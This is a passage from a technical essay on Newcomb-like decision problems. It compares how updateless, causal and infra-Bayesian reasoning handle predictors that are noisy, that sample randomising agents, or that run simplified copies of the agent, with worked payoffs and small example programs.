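A small error rate removes the contradiction. Leong imagines a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver takes the agent to town whether or not it would pay, and otherwise the driver predicts perfectly. An agent that never pays could then end up in town, so even when the number is 120 we can sensibly ask what the agent would have done had the number been 1. On Leong's figures, the policy of paying is worth −50 and the policy of refusing is worth −999,900. With no error, refusing would be worth −1,000,000, so the noise barely affects the comparison of policies.

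Leong nonetheless doubted that this settles the original question, since an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor and a slightly imperfect one differently. The doubt seems right to me only for an S that does treat them differently. Suppose S pays drivers it knows to be infallible and cheats the rest. A perfect driver should give S a lift. But if we work out that driver's prediction by pretending that the driver errs once in 10,000, we give S a description of a fallible driver, so S answers "don't pay" and we leave it in the desert. If S ignores the difference, adding the small error rate is harmless.

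Leong's own solution keeps the predictor exact. He argues that it is meaningful to ask how a never-payer responds to an impossible *input*, though not what it does in an impossible situation. In his formal version, one algorithm turns a sequence of observations, such as "desert, then town", into a number that identifies a model of the world. The agent's decision algorithm then takes that number and returns an action. Only an agent that pays can really be in the situation this sequence describes, but a never-payer's algorithm still returns "don't pay" when given the number. The driver predicts that response.

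After rereading Dai, Leong added a note saying that updateless decision theory already does something very similar. His follow-up, *A Short Note on UDT*, stresses that the theory maps inputs to outputs, not situations to outputs. Any real agent must respond to an input, even if only by crashing. In the program above, S("full") therefore returns a value even if a full box never appears.

A commenter on the follow-up objected that if observations are only an index for looking up an action, the agent discards the information they carry about the world. Leong replied that the index isn't arbitrary, because agents that can reach the situation read the same observations as a description of it. The commenter also suggested that people usually treat the desert and the town as separate places where the agent can be located, whatever the driver decides. On that reading, an impossible town is still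 "real enough" to contain an agent that chooses.

Leong's distinction is enough for writing world programs, because it specifies what the predictor computes, and an S that selects its whole policy first doesn't need to reason from the contradictory observation. The distinction is less useful to an agent that does reason from its observations. Such an agent may have to learn what kind of predictor it faces.

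### Worst cases and unrefuted predictions

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, approaches the problem through learning. In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis replaces the single probability distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis with a convex set of distributions, such as all those that give an event a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set. Kosoy told Filan that this suits Newcomb-like problems because an agent can't fully model an environment that contains a predictor of itself, and a set of distributions can leave open whatever the agent can't model.

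Appel and Kosoy's *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020) puts a predictor into this form by writing a separate environment for each policy the predictor might have forecast. To link the forecast to the agent's real policy, it adds a rule called Nirvana, which gives the agent infinite reward if it ever acts against the forecast. An environment in which the agent has some chance of contradicting the forecast can then never be the worst case. With an opaque box, the agent always gets to contradict a false forecast, so only the environment with the true forecast can be the worst case, and one-boxing wins.

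This construction fails for transparent boxes with an exact predictor. Suppose the agent's policy is to one-box on full and two-box on empty, while the environment contains the false forecast "two-boxes either way". The box is empty, the agent takes both boxes, and the forecast looks correct. The agent could refute it only by seeing a full box, but the forecast keeps the box empty. The false forecast therefore stays in the set, and the worst case is $1,000. Always two-boxing has the same worst case, so the theory ranks the two policies equally, although under updateless reasoning the first is worth $999,000 more.

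If the predictor's 10 percent error sometimes fills the box despite the forecast, the agent has a chance of infinite reward in that environment. That environment can then no longer be the worst case, and the policy is again worth $900,100. Any error rate above zero rules out that worst case, so the theory's evaluation jumps at exactly zero error even though the updateless values change smoothly.

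Exact prediction causes no trouble in some other problems with observations. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega wrongly expects the agent to refuse, the coin still has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, in which case the agent pays. If an exact predictor calls S("empty") and wrongly expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and the agent refutes the forecast by one-boxing. According to Appel and Kosoy, the construction works when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it, and fails when the agent makes a good situation worse to bring it about. Parfit's Hitchhiker with a perfect driver is an example of the second kind, since a false forecast leaves the agent in the desert with no chance to pay.

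The condition that separates these problems is called *pseudocausality*. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, explains it roughly as follows. A problem fails the condition if some inferior policy differs from the best policy only in situations that never arise under the inferior one. Always two-boxing is such a policy here, because it differs from the best policy only when the agent sees a full box, and an agent that always two-boxes never sees one.

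This later post replaces infinite reward with missing probability. When the agent contradicts a forecast, that branch of the history stops, and its probability adds nothing to the expected loss. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, a small error rate is no longer enough to determine the best policy in a single round. The post considers a predictor that fills the box with probability ε for an agent that would two-box on full, and never errs about one that wouldn't. In one round, one-boxing on full and two-boxing on empty has the same worst-case loss as always two-boxing, about 0.9 if ε is 0.1.

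Repetition separates one-boxing on full from always two-boxing, because each round gives the agent another chance to see a full box and contradict a false forecast. The loss from a forecast that is false in every round is therefore multiplied by 1 − ε with each added round. At ε = 0.1, this loss is about 0.35 over ten rounds and below 0.001 over 66, while the loss from always two-boxing stays at 0.9. Over enough rounds, the agent does best to one-box on full. A smaller error rate requires more rounds, and with no errors, no number of rounds is enough. The simulation by Aryal and colleagues doesn't test this limit, because its box was opaque.

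Appel and Kosoy also offer ways to keep the exact predictor. One gives the ruled-out observation an infinitesimal probability and requires the worst-case calculation to include it. Another makes the agent occasionally do the opposite of what it intends. The predictor foresees these slips and compares its forecast with the agent's intention. A third drops the separate environments and assigns each policy its possible outcomes directly. For a single known problem, this reproduces updateless reasoning exactly.

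They concede that analysing the standard problems this way is "cheating, in a sense", since it assumes that the agent already holds the right hypothesis. They find it more interesting to ask whether an agent could learn the problem by meeting it repeatedly. Observations that the hypothesis rules out are an obstacle to this learning, because an agent that sees one would ordinarily abandon the hypothesis, and with it the reason for one-boxing. If the hypothesis allows for even rare errors, the agent can see the full box and still believe in the predictor.

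## A predictor that samples an agent who may randomise

An agent that can toss a coin has more policies available than "always one-box" and "always two-box". It could one-box 70 percent of the time, for example. A predictor that runs this agent once gets a single answer, and the agent may answer differently when it faces the real boxes. The predictor could also run the agent many times, or read the 70 percent from the agent's code. All these methods can be 90 percent accurate about agents that never randomise, yet they reward different policies.

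### From two response rates to a curve

The dependence function F(p) gives the probability of a one-boxing forecast when S one-boxes with probability p. For `flip` and `guess`, it was 0.1 + 0.8p. The response rates are its values at the endpoints, F(1) = q1 and F(0) = q2. These two values are enough if S is deterministic, but if S may randomise, the values in between also matter.

Suppose the forecast and the real choice are independent once p is fixed. The agent always takes the opaque box, and it takes the transparent one with probability 1 − p, so

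average payoff = 1,000,000 × F(p) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

An agent that two-boxes slightly more often gains a little from the transparent box and, if F falls, loses something from the opaque one. The gain and loss balance where the slope of F is 0.001, which is also the threshold the response gap had to exceed. Under `flip` the slope is 0.8 everywhere, so each extra percentage point of one-boxing is worth $7,990, and S should always one-box. A randomised policy can beat both deterministic ones only if F isn't a straight line.

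### Running the code and reading it

Suppose S ends with the line `return "one-box" if chance(0.7) else "two-box"`. A predictor that calls S gets one of the two strings, but a predictor that analyses the source code can find the 0.7 and use it in any way.

Reading p doesn't necessarily change the problem. Neal mentions computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor should fill the opaque box with probability p. Then F(p) = p, just as if the predictor had called S once, and S should always one-box. Nozick's original paper has a harsher rule: the opaque box stays empty if the player randomises at all, so F is 1 at p = 1 and 0 everywhere else. Neal finds this as odd as leaving the box empty whenever a player uses logarithms while deliberating.

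Repeated calls are useful samples only if S randomises afresh each time. Neal describes a player who one-boxes if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The player doesn't know the result before doing the sum, but every accurate simulation gets the same result, so this S is deterministic for the predictor.

Cooper and colleagues assume that each run randomises independently, and they use a game called the Adversarial Offer to show how much this matters. The agent can buy one of two boxes for $1 or decline both. The predictor simulates the agent once and puts $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the two runs randomise independently, an agent that chooses a box by coin toss finds the money half the time, for an average profit of $0.50. If both runs get the same coin toss, the agent always buys the empty box and loses $1, so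 it should decline.

### What a finite number of runs can produce

Suppose the predictor runs S N times and forecasts one-boxing with probability g(k) if k of the runs one-boxed. Then

F(p) = Σ g(k) × C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from 0 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k runs one-box. Any noise is in the g(k). For `flip`, N is 1, g(1) is 0.9 and g(0) is 0.1.

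Cooper and colleagues prove that a dependence can come from N independent runs plus noise exactly when the probability of each forecast can be written as a polynomial of degree at most N with no negative coefficients. The variables here are p and 1 − p. One direction follows from the formula above, where every coefficient is a probability times a positive whole number. The other follows by multiplying the polynomial's shorter terms by p + (1 − p), which equals 1, until every term has N factors. The values of g(k) can then be read off from the coefficients.

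A minus sign in the polynomial is no obstacle if the polynomial can be rewritten in terms of p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. For example, 3p² − 2p³ equals p³ + 3p²(1 − p), the probability that at least two of three runs one-box.

The condition also applies to the forecast of two-boxing, so a predictor may need more runs than the degree of F. For example, F(p) = 3p(1 − p) has degree 2, but two runs disagree with probability only 2p(1 − p). Three runs fail to be unanimous with probability 3p(1 − p), so a predictor that runs S three times and forecasts one-boxing unless all three agree has the required F.

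No number of runs gives F(p) = 4p(1 − p), another example from Cooper and colleagues. This predictor always forecasts one-boxing for an agent that tosses a fair coin, but never for an agent that always two-boxes. If it runs the coin-tosser N times, there is a 1 in 2^N chance that every run comes out as "two-box", as it would for the other agent. The predictor can't tell the two agents apart in that case, so it can't be certain to give them different forecasts.

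With only two choices, this is the only way a polynomial can fail. If F stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does, some finite number of runs is enough. The only other polynomials that work are the constants 0 and 1.

### The twins' dilemma

A variant of the prisoner's dilemma in the same paper shows how a curved F affects the best policy. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must either cooperate (stay silent) or defect (testify against her sister). A drug erases Theodora's memory of her first decision, so she decides twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 units of utility if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only she cooperates.

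The twins reason alike. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea's expected utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

Always cooperating and always defecting are both worth about 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Occasional defection helps because it gains Dorothea 2 units each time and rarely changes the majority of three simulations.

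In the second version, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), and Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random 20 percent of the time. Dorothea's best policy is now to aim to cooperate every time. Theodora could simulate Dorothea N times and put the share of runs that cooperated into the formula in place of p. No finite number of runs can match the formula exactly, because a square root isn't a polynomial, but the approximation improves as N grows. If p is 0.5, the true value is 0.707, and the simulation gives an average of 0.632 with one run and 0.690 with four.

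Cooper and colleagues show that this method can approximate every continuous F. As the number of runs grows, the largest error over all p tends to zero, and the best policies for the approximations approach the best policies for the original problem.

Continuity is also necessary. Every sampled F is a polynomial and therefore continuous, so if the target function has a jump, F must be off by at least half the jump's height somewhere nearby. Under Nozick's rule, the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent randomises, so the target jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 1. A predictor could imitate this rule by running S a thousand times and filling the box only if every run one-boxes. But an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.9998 would pass this test 82 percent of the time, while the actual rule would always leave its box empty.

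A discontinuous problem may have no best policy. Suppose the predictor reads p and forecasts one-boxing only if p is strictly greater than one half. S should then keep p just above one half, but whatever value it picks, a slightly lower one that is still above one half is better.

Cooper and colleagues use a problem in which a predictor poisons the wine if the agent has any chance of drinking it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100 and abstaining 0, so the agent should never drink. If the predictor instead runs the agent N times and poisons the wine only if the agent drinks in at least one run, a small chance of drinking usually goes undetected. The best policy is then to drink with a probability of about 1 in 202N. This probability approaches zero as N grows, but for any finite N the agent should sometimes drink.

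### Three votes and a 10 percent error

Here is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs S three times, goes with the majority, and then reverses the result one time in ten:

```
def majority():
    votes = [S("two boxes") for run in range(3)]
    prediction = "one-box" if votes.count("one-box") >= 2 else "two-box"
    if chance(0.1):
        prediction = other(prediction)
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
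```

If S is deterministic, all three votes agree and the payoff is the same as in `flip`. If S randomises, F(p) = 0.1 + 0.8(3p² − 2p³). Its slope is 4.8p(1 − p), which equals 0.001 when p(1 − p) = 1/4,800. Of the two solutions, p ≈ 0.9998 has the higher payoff.

S should two-box about twice in 10,000 tries. Let e be the small probability that it two-boxes. In the real choice, two-boxing with probability e gains S an average of 1,000e dollars. In the simulations, the majority changes only if at least two of the three runs two-box, which has a probability of about 3e² and costs S $800,000. Because e² shrinks faster than e, the gain outweighs the expected loss when e is small enough. At the best e, S gains an average of about 21 cents from the transparent box and loses about 10 cents from the opaque one, so it ends up about ten cents ahead of always one-boxing.

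Neal analyses the same predictor without the 10 percent error. The player then does best by one-boxing with probability about 0.99983, which pays $1,000,000.08 on average, eight cents more than always one-boxing. The prediction matches the real choice about 99.983 percent of the time, and in nearly all the mismatches the player two-boxes and still gets the million. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated players are one person who necessarily makes one choice.

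Neal reaches this case by asking how a predictor could predict human beings almost perfectly. A choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks, so he thinks the predictor would have to scan the player in great detail and simulate their thoughts faster than real time. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy. A cruder copy might be good enough for predicting most people, but he suspects that some people would often choose differently from their copies. A predictor could make up for this by running several simulations with different random details and predicting the majority choice.

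However, his calculation includes only variation that the players create deliberately, not accidental differences, such as one simulation getting distracted. Adding such errors removes the advantage of randomising. Suppose each simulation independently returns the wrong answer with probability d. The votes then sometimes split even if S always one-boxes, so one more vote for two-boxing can tip the majority. At p = 1, the slope of F is 6d(1 − d)(1 − 2d), which exceeds 0.001 once d is above about 1 in 6,000. Above that error rate, S should always one-box, unless the simulations are almost random.

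If d is about 0.196, the majority predicts a deterministic S correctly 90 percent of the time, as in `majority`. But the slope at p = 1 is about 0.57, so even rare two-boxing is expensive. The two programs have the same number of runs and the same accuracy, so whether S should randomise depends only on where the noise enters.

### A predictor that uses the probability itself

Now suppose the predictor reads p from the code, forecasts one-boxing if p is at least one half, and then errs 10 percent of the time:

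```
def threshold():
    p = read_probability(S, "two boxes")
    prediction = "one-box" if p >= 0.5 else "two-box"
    if chance(0.1):
        prediction = other(prediction)
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
```

F is 0.9 when p is at least one half and 0.1 otherwise. Raising p above one half doesn't make the opaque box more likely to be full, so the best policy for S is to toss a fair coin. S then has a 90 percent chance of a full box and takes the extra $1,000 half the time, for an average of $900,500.

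| Probability of one-boxing | One run (`flip`) | Majority of three runs | Predictor reads p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000.00 | $900,000.00 | $900,000.00 |
| 0.9998 | $899,840.20 | $900,000.10 | $900,000.20 |
| 0.5 | $500,500.00 | $500,500.00 | $900,500.00 |
| 0 | $101,000.00 | $101,000.00 | $101,000.00 |

The top and bottom rows are each the same across the three predictors because all three have response rates of 0.9 and 0.1. These rates determine the payoffs of a deterministic agent, but a predictor that punishes coin-tossing can have the same rates as one that rewards it.

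As the predictor takes more samples, the best policy moves closer to a coin toss. With five runs instead of three, S should one-box about 99.35 percent of the time, which gains about $4.32 on average over always one-boxing. With 101 runs, S should one-box about 70 percent of the time, and the average gain is about $290. But at exactly p = 0.5, the majority is equally likely to go either way for any odd number of runs, so S gets only $500,500 on average.

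A coin toss also changes what "90 percent accurate" means. No predictor can match an independent fair coin more than half the time, so `threshold` forecasts the real choice correctly only 50 percent of the time under the best policy. Neal notes that if observers can see p, they could instead count a forecast of one-boxing as correct whenever p is at least one half. By that standard, `threshold` is still right 90 percent of the time.

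He gives an example of how randomising players cause trouble. Half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart forecasts each group's likelier choice, so it is correct for 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the forecast is "one-box". If they then happen to two-box, they know that the forecast is wrong and the box is full. Once the player knows the policy, the act gives no further information about the forecast, so the 80 percent figures can't be used as response rates for that act. S has to compare the values of F for different policies.

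Aryal and colleagues describe the predictor in their infra-Bayesian experiment as reading the agent's policy, but its F(p) is a straight line, so a single noisy call to the agent would have given the same results. With their prizes of $10 and $1, the average payoff at accuracy α is 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p. The coefficient of p changes sign at the 55 percent threshold, where every policy earns $5.50. Because the payoff is linear in p, the agent could never gain by randomising, although its candidate policies included randomised ones.

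Predicting from the majority of three runs would have been a harder test. At 90 percent accuracy and with the same prizes, the best policy would one-box about 97.9 percent of the time and gain about one cent over the $9 expected from always one-boxing. An agent that compared policies in steps of five percentage points would miss this policy.

### Doubt about being the simulated run

An agent choosing a policy doesn't need to know which run of S it is in. An agent using causal decision theory normally two-boxes, but uncertainty about which run it is in can lead it to choose the same policy as the first agent. If the predictor simulates S, the agent may be in the simulated run, where its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

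Cooper and colleagues work this out for their 75 percent accurate predictor, where a coin toss decides between a simulation and a random filling. An agent that is deliberating could be in three situations. It may be the real agent after a random filling, the real agent after a simulation, or the simulation itself. One rule for dividing belief among them, called thirding after a puzzle about a sleeper who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, weights each situation by the expected number of runs in it. Here each gets one third. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so the average gain is

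1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667.

The rival rule, halfing, keeps the coin at even odds and splits the half with a simulation equally between the simulated run and the real one. The agent then has a one in four chance of being the simulation. One-boxing has an expected gain of $249,250 over two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes under this rule too.

Under thirding, the causal calculation also recovers the value of the policy. The agent runs 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, the gain from always one-boxing over always two-boxing. The same holds for the 90 percent predictors. Under `flip`, the agent is the simulation with probability 1/2, and one-boxing there raises the chance of a full box by 0.8, so one-boxing gains $399,500 per run, and there are two runs. Under `guess`, it gains about $443,889 per run, and there are 1.8 runs on average. Multiplying the gain per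 run by the number of runs gives $799,000 in both cases.

With several simulations, this reasoning can lead to the best policy but doesn't have to. Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it sees no causal advantage in doing anything else. They prove that when a dependence comes from independent runs, the best policy is always ratifiable under thirding, but other policies may be too. In the first version of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea can settle on cooperating with probability 0.88, on always defecting, or on cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy.

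The same happens under `majority`. An agent that expects every run to two-box also two-boxes, because it thinks its own vote can't change the majority, and it averages $101,000. An agent that expects every run to one-box also thinks its vote makes no difference, so it is tempted to take both boxes in case it is the real one. At p ≈ 0.9998, the reasons for one-boxing and two-boxing balance, and the agent has no reason to change. An updateless agent never gets stuck at $101,000, because it compares whole policies and changes all four runs at once. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and co-authors that shows a similar weakness in reinforcement learning. Agents that learn a value for each action can settle only on ratifiable policies in such problems, so they may never reach the best policy.

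The causal argument also works only if the simulation cares about the real agent's money. Neal points out that a simulated player presumably stops existing soon after choosing. If it cared only about its own winnings, it should choose as if it were real, and causal decision theory would again recommend two-boxing. He finds such indifference bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real player and can't rule out being that player. The question doesn't arise in a world program, because S maximises the program's final payoff whichever call it is choosing in.

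A causal reasoner can go wrong if it imagines that the predictor reads its policy instead of sampling it. Cooper and colleagues tried this assumption on another version of the Adversarial Offer, in which the predictor runs the agent four times and puts money in a box only if all four runs agree. The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6 percent of the time, favouring one of the two by roughly 79 to 21. This policy is ratifiable if the agent thinks of itself as one of four samples. But if an agent that leans towards box 1 thinks the predictor applies F directly to its whole policy, it prefers to take box 2 every time, whether it is the real agent or the predictor's input, and so abandons the best policy.

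When no finite number of runs can reproduce the dependence F, Cooper and colleagues match only its slope at the policy the agent expects to follow. This makes the best policy ratifiable whenever F has a slope everywhere, as it does in the square-root version of the twins' dilemma.

No such method can handle the poisoned wine case. An agent that expects never to drink also expects the wine to be safe, so if it is the real agent, drinking looks better than abstaining. If it is inside the predictor, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink. As long as the agent gives some credence to being real, it prefers to drink, so abstaining isn't ratifiable. An updateless agent abstains, because never drinking is worth 0 and drinking with any probability p above zero is worth −100p.

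## A predictor that runs a simplified copy of the agent

The sampling predictors ran S in full, often several times. A predictor that lacks the resources to do this might run a simplified copy of S, which omits some of its input, output or internal detail, or runs for less time. The copy's mistakes come from what was left out, so it mispredicts particular agents rather than a random tenth of them. An agent that knows what is missing can sometimes cause a mistake on purpose.

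Dai's first-bit program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* is a simplified copy, and so is his program that agrees with S on only some inputs. He didn't build a decision problem around either.

It is unclear whether a simplified copy could predict people. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson suggests that predicting whether you will one-box is "you-complete", meaning a reliable predictor would need a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to a second you. Neal is more hopeful about cruder copies, at least for most people. Both discuss very reliable prediction, and 90 percent accuracy presumably requires a less detailed copy.

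*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests that an agent's control over approximate models of itself should "drop off sharply" as the logical correlation between agent and model weakens. In the programs below, the drop depends more on which details the simplified copy leaves out than on how much it leaves out.

### Less input

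Suppose the predictor can't reproduce the whole room, so it gives S a summary that leaves out the clock on the wall:

```
def less_input():
    prediction = S("two boxes")
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes, clock"))
```

The copy is S running on a trimmed input that leaves out the clock. It gives the same answer as the real agent if S ignores the clock, but S doesn't have to. The best policy is to one-box when the input has no clock and two-box when it has one. Under this policy, the predictor always wrongly predicts one-boxing and fills the opaque box, and the real agent takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000.

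Such a predictor can still have a 90 percent record. Suppose that of 100 past players, 60 one-boxed and 30 two-boxed regardless of whether they had a clock, and the other 10 used the trick. The predictor was right about everyone except those 10. Everyone who took one box found $1,000,000, as did 10 of the 40 who took both. If S treated these frequencies as response rates, it would value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $251,000. But most of the record comes from players who ignored the clock, and an S that uses the clock can earn more than either figure.

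The trick gains only $1,000, however, and S risks the million if it is wrong about what the summary omits. To include this risk, let a clock appear in the simulation with probability a and in reality with probability b:

```
def blurred(a, b):
    simulated = "clock" if chance(a) else "no clock"
    real = "clock" if chance(b) else "no clock"
    prediction = S(simulated)
    return payoff(prediction, S(real))
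```

An S that two-boxes only when it sees a clock averages $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000b. This is more than the $1,000,000 from always one-boxing only if the clock is over a thousand times as likely in reality as in the simulation (b > 1,000a). If the real room always has a clock and one simulation in a hundred includes it, this policy averages $991,000, so S should always one-box. If noise makes the two inputs indistinguishable, a equals b, and one-boxing is best whatever S sees.

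Causal reasoning gives the same threshold if the agent might be the simulation and cares about the real agent's winnings. With equal odds of being real or simulated, the player in Neal's version gains $499,500 on average by one-boxing. If the player then sees a clock, the odds of being real rather than simulated become b to a. One-boxing still has a positive expected gain as long as b is less than 1,000 times a.

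Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation that is good enough to fool the player but right only 70 percent of the time. That seems correct for people whose choices depend on small details. But an S that ignores everything except the boxes is easy to predict from even a crude summary, so a record of accurate predictions isn't evidence that the simulation is convincing.

Real agents might have many ways to tell whether they are in a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that its players can't tell, and considers two objections to this assumption. The practical objection is that a sufficiently capable agent could always pick an experiment at random and expose the simulation. It might compare the positions of the stars with old records, or count the memory errors that cosmic rays cause. The predictor would have to simulate a plausible result for whichever test the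 agent picked.

Neal would therefore have the predictor simulate the room as well as the player, and isolate the real room from the outside world. In his earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, a friend stands beside the player. If the player is a simulation, the friend may not really be there, but the simulation would still have to include an imitation of the friend, because otherwise the friend's presence would have the same effect as the clock.

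The other objection is that perhaps no simulation can be conscious, and an agent can tell that it is conscious. Neal says in a footnote that a player who knew this would know they were real, and he would then treat the prediction like one based on categories, which favours two-boxing. He doesn't argue for this, and it doesn't work for an S in a world program. If the copy runs the same code on the same string, it also concludes "I am conscious, so I must be real" and two-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty. S can exploit a difference between the two runs only if that difference changes its output.

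### Less output

In the ordinary problem, S makes a single two-way choice, so a copy that drops part of the output keeps either the whole choice or none of it. For a partial loss, replace the $1,000 with ten $100 bills, and let S return the number of bills it takes as a four-digit binary number from 0000 to 1010. The predictor keeps the first few digits and fills the opaque box if they are all zero:

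```
def less_output(kept):
    digits = S("ten bills")[:kept]
    opaque = 1000000 if "1" not in digits else 0
    return opaque + 100 * int(S("ten bills"), 2)
```

The last line converts the binary number into an ordinary one. If `kept` is 1, the predictor uses Dai's first-bit program. The first digit is 0 for every number up to seven, so S should return 0111, which means taking seven bills and earning $1,000,700. If the copy keeps two digits, S should take three bills, and if it keeps three, S should take one. S should leave all the bills only if the copy keeps all four digits.

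This copy is never wrong about the digits it keeps. It makes mistakes only if we use it to answer another question, such as whether the player will take no bills. For example, if 90 percent of past players took either none or all ten of the bills and the rest took seven, a copy that keeps one digit has answered that question correctly 90 percent of the time.

S's control depends on which digits the copy keeps, so the number of shared digits is a poor measure of it. A copy that keeps the last three digits shares as much of the output as one that keeps the first three. But against the last three digits, S can return 1000, which takes eight bills and earns $1,000,800, while its best result against the first three is $1,000,100.

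### Less time

A predictor may have the right input and the full code but not enough time. The one below stops S after T steps and uses a default answer if S hasn't finished:

```
def less_time(T, default):
    answer = run(S, "two boxes", T)
    prediction = default if answer is None else answer
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
```

| What S does | Default is two-boxing | Default is one-boxing |
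|---|---|---|
| One-boxes within T steps | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes within T steps | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxes after T steps | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes after T steps | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In 2012, Vladimir Slepnev posed the version with two-boxing as the default and called it the limited predictor problem. In this version, two agents that both one-box can receive payoffs that differ by $1,000,000. One might be a single line of code that returns "one-box", while the other might compare every policy, reach the same conclusion after the deadline and find an empty box. If 10 percent of past players one-boxed too late and the rest finished in time, the predictor has been right 90 percent of the time.

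S may not know exactly when the deadline falls. If it one-boxes with a probability d of being late, it earns an average of $1,000,000(1 − d). Two-boxing earns $1,000 whether or not S is late, so S should one-box unless d is above 0.999. Each percentage point that longer thinking adds to d costs a one-boxing S an average of $10,000. If S knows it has missed the deadline, it should two-box, which doesn't harm the prediction because the predictor has already stopped watching.

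Slepnev wanted to know whether an agent that finds its answer by proof can meet the deadline. Such an agent searches for proofs that a given output leads to a given payoff, then returns the output with the highest payoff it can prove. He first gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Because the oracle answers instantly, the agent's own running time has a known limit. If T exceeds that limit, the agent can establish that the predictor will predict it correctly, and it one-boxes.

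Without an oracle, the agent usually fails, even if T is very large. Suppose T is a large random number, with no description much shorter than its own digits. The predictor's code has to contain T, and any proof about the world program has to include that code, so the proof is longer than log T bits. Searching through all possible proofs takes a number of steps exponential in their length, which is more than T. If T is about a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, and there are more than a million 20-bit strings to search. Giving the agent a larger random deadline doesn't help, because the proof gets longer too.

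The agent can succeed if T is huge but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents. Slepnev designed an agent for this case whose proofs account for its own running time. If the proof it needs has length L, the agent finishes within g(L) steps, where g is a known function. It one-boxes whenever T is larger than g(L). In his example, g is doubly exponential, so the predictor's code would have to define T with something like a triple exponential.

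Slepnev drew the broader conclusion that a program can control its running time as well as its output. It works out how the payoff depends on both and then chooses both. His agent handles problems where giving the same answer sooner never hurts. Changing the default to one-boxing breaks this condition, because S then does best by stalling past the deadline and taking both boxes. (If S has much more time than the predictor, it may be able to run the predictor itself, which causes a different difficulty.)

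### Less internal detail

The predictor might also read S's source code, sort it into a type and forecast whatever programs of that type usually do:

```
def less_detail():
    kind = classify(source_code(S))
    prediction = usual_choice[kind]
    return payoff(prediction, S("two boxes"))
```

Here `usual_choice` is a table that the predictor compiled earlier from other programs. The table could be right 90 percent of the time, but S needs to know whether its type would have been different if it had chosen differently.

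The response gap is sometimes easy to work out. Suppose `classify` reads the copyright notice in the comments, and programs from one company happen to one-box far more often than programs from another. The notice would be the same whatever S returned, so the response gap is zero and S should two-box. Now suppose `classify` finds the line that produces S's answer and checks what it returns. A program with a different answer would have a different line there, so S has about as much control over the prediction as it has over the result of an exact call.

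Many classifiers would fall somewhere in between. Such a classifier might recognise a style of reasoning, such as comparing expected payoffs. If S kept this style but reached a different conclusion, its type would stay the same. The table entry would stay the same too, unless the earlier programs reason so much like S that they would also have reached the new conclusion, which would be a logical dependence between separate programs.

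We could instead suppose that S was a different sort of program, as Schwarz suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Functional decision theory's logical counterfactuals can require the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility, since some agents do choose A. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain it follows their theory and holds this fixed in every supposition, but they don't explain why.

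This matters a great deal for `less_detail`. Suppose the type is "follows functional decision theory" and the table's entry for it doesn't depend on what S returns. If S holds its theory fixed, the gap is zero. On Schwarz's supposition, S might belong to another type, so the forecast could change with the choice. But the supposition must be restricted. If it includes everything typical of agents who choose A, then in the smoking lesion, an agent who supposes it is the kind that smokes must also suppose it probably has the lesion, and updateless reasoning was meant to ignore that correlation.

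A more detailed classification doesn't necessarily make the predictor more accurate. Neal points out that detailed information about one human brain would differ greatly from anything the predictor has recorded about other people, so the predictor would have no general pattern to apply. For programs, the extreme case is a type that contains only S. That type has no history, so the predictor may have to run S to fill in the table entry, which turns the classifier into an exact call.

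### What a table of inputs and outputs leaves out

Updateless reasoning compares policies, which are tables from inputs to outputs. The table determines the payoff for `less_input` and `less_output`, but not for `less_time` and `less_detail`. In those cases, two programs can one-box on every input and still get different payoffs because one is slower or has a different copyright notice, so the policy "always one-box" has no single value to compare with the value of "always two-box".

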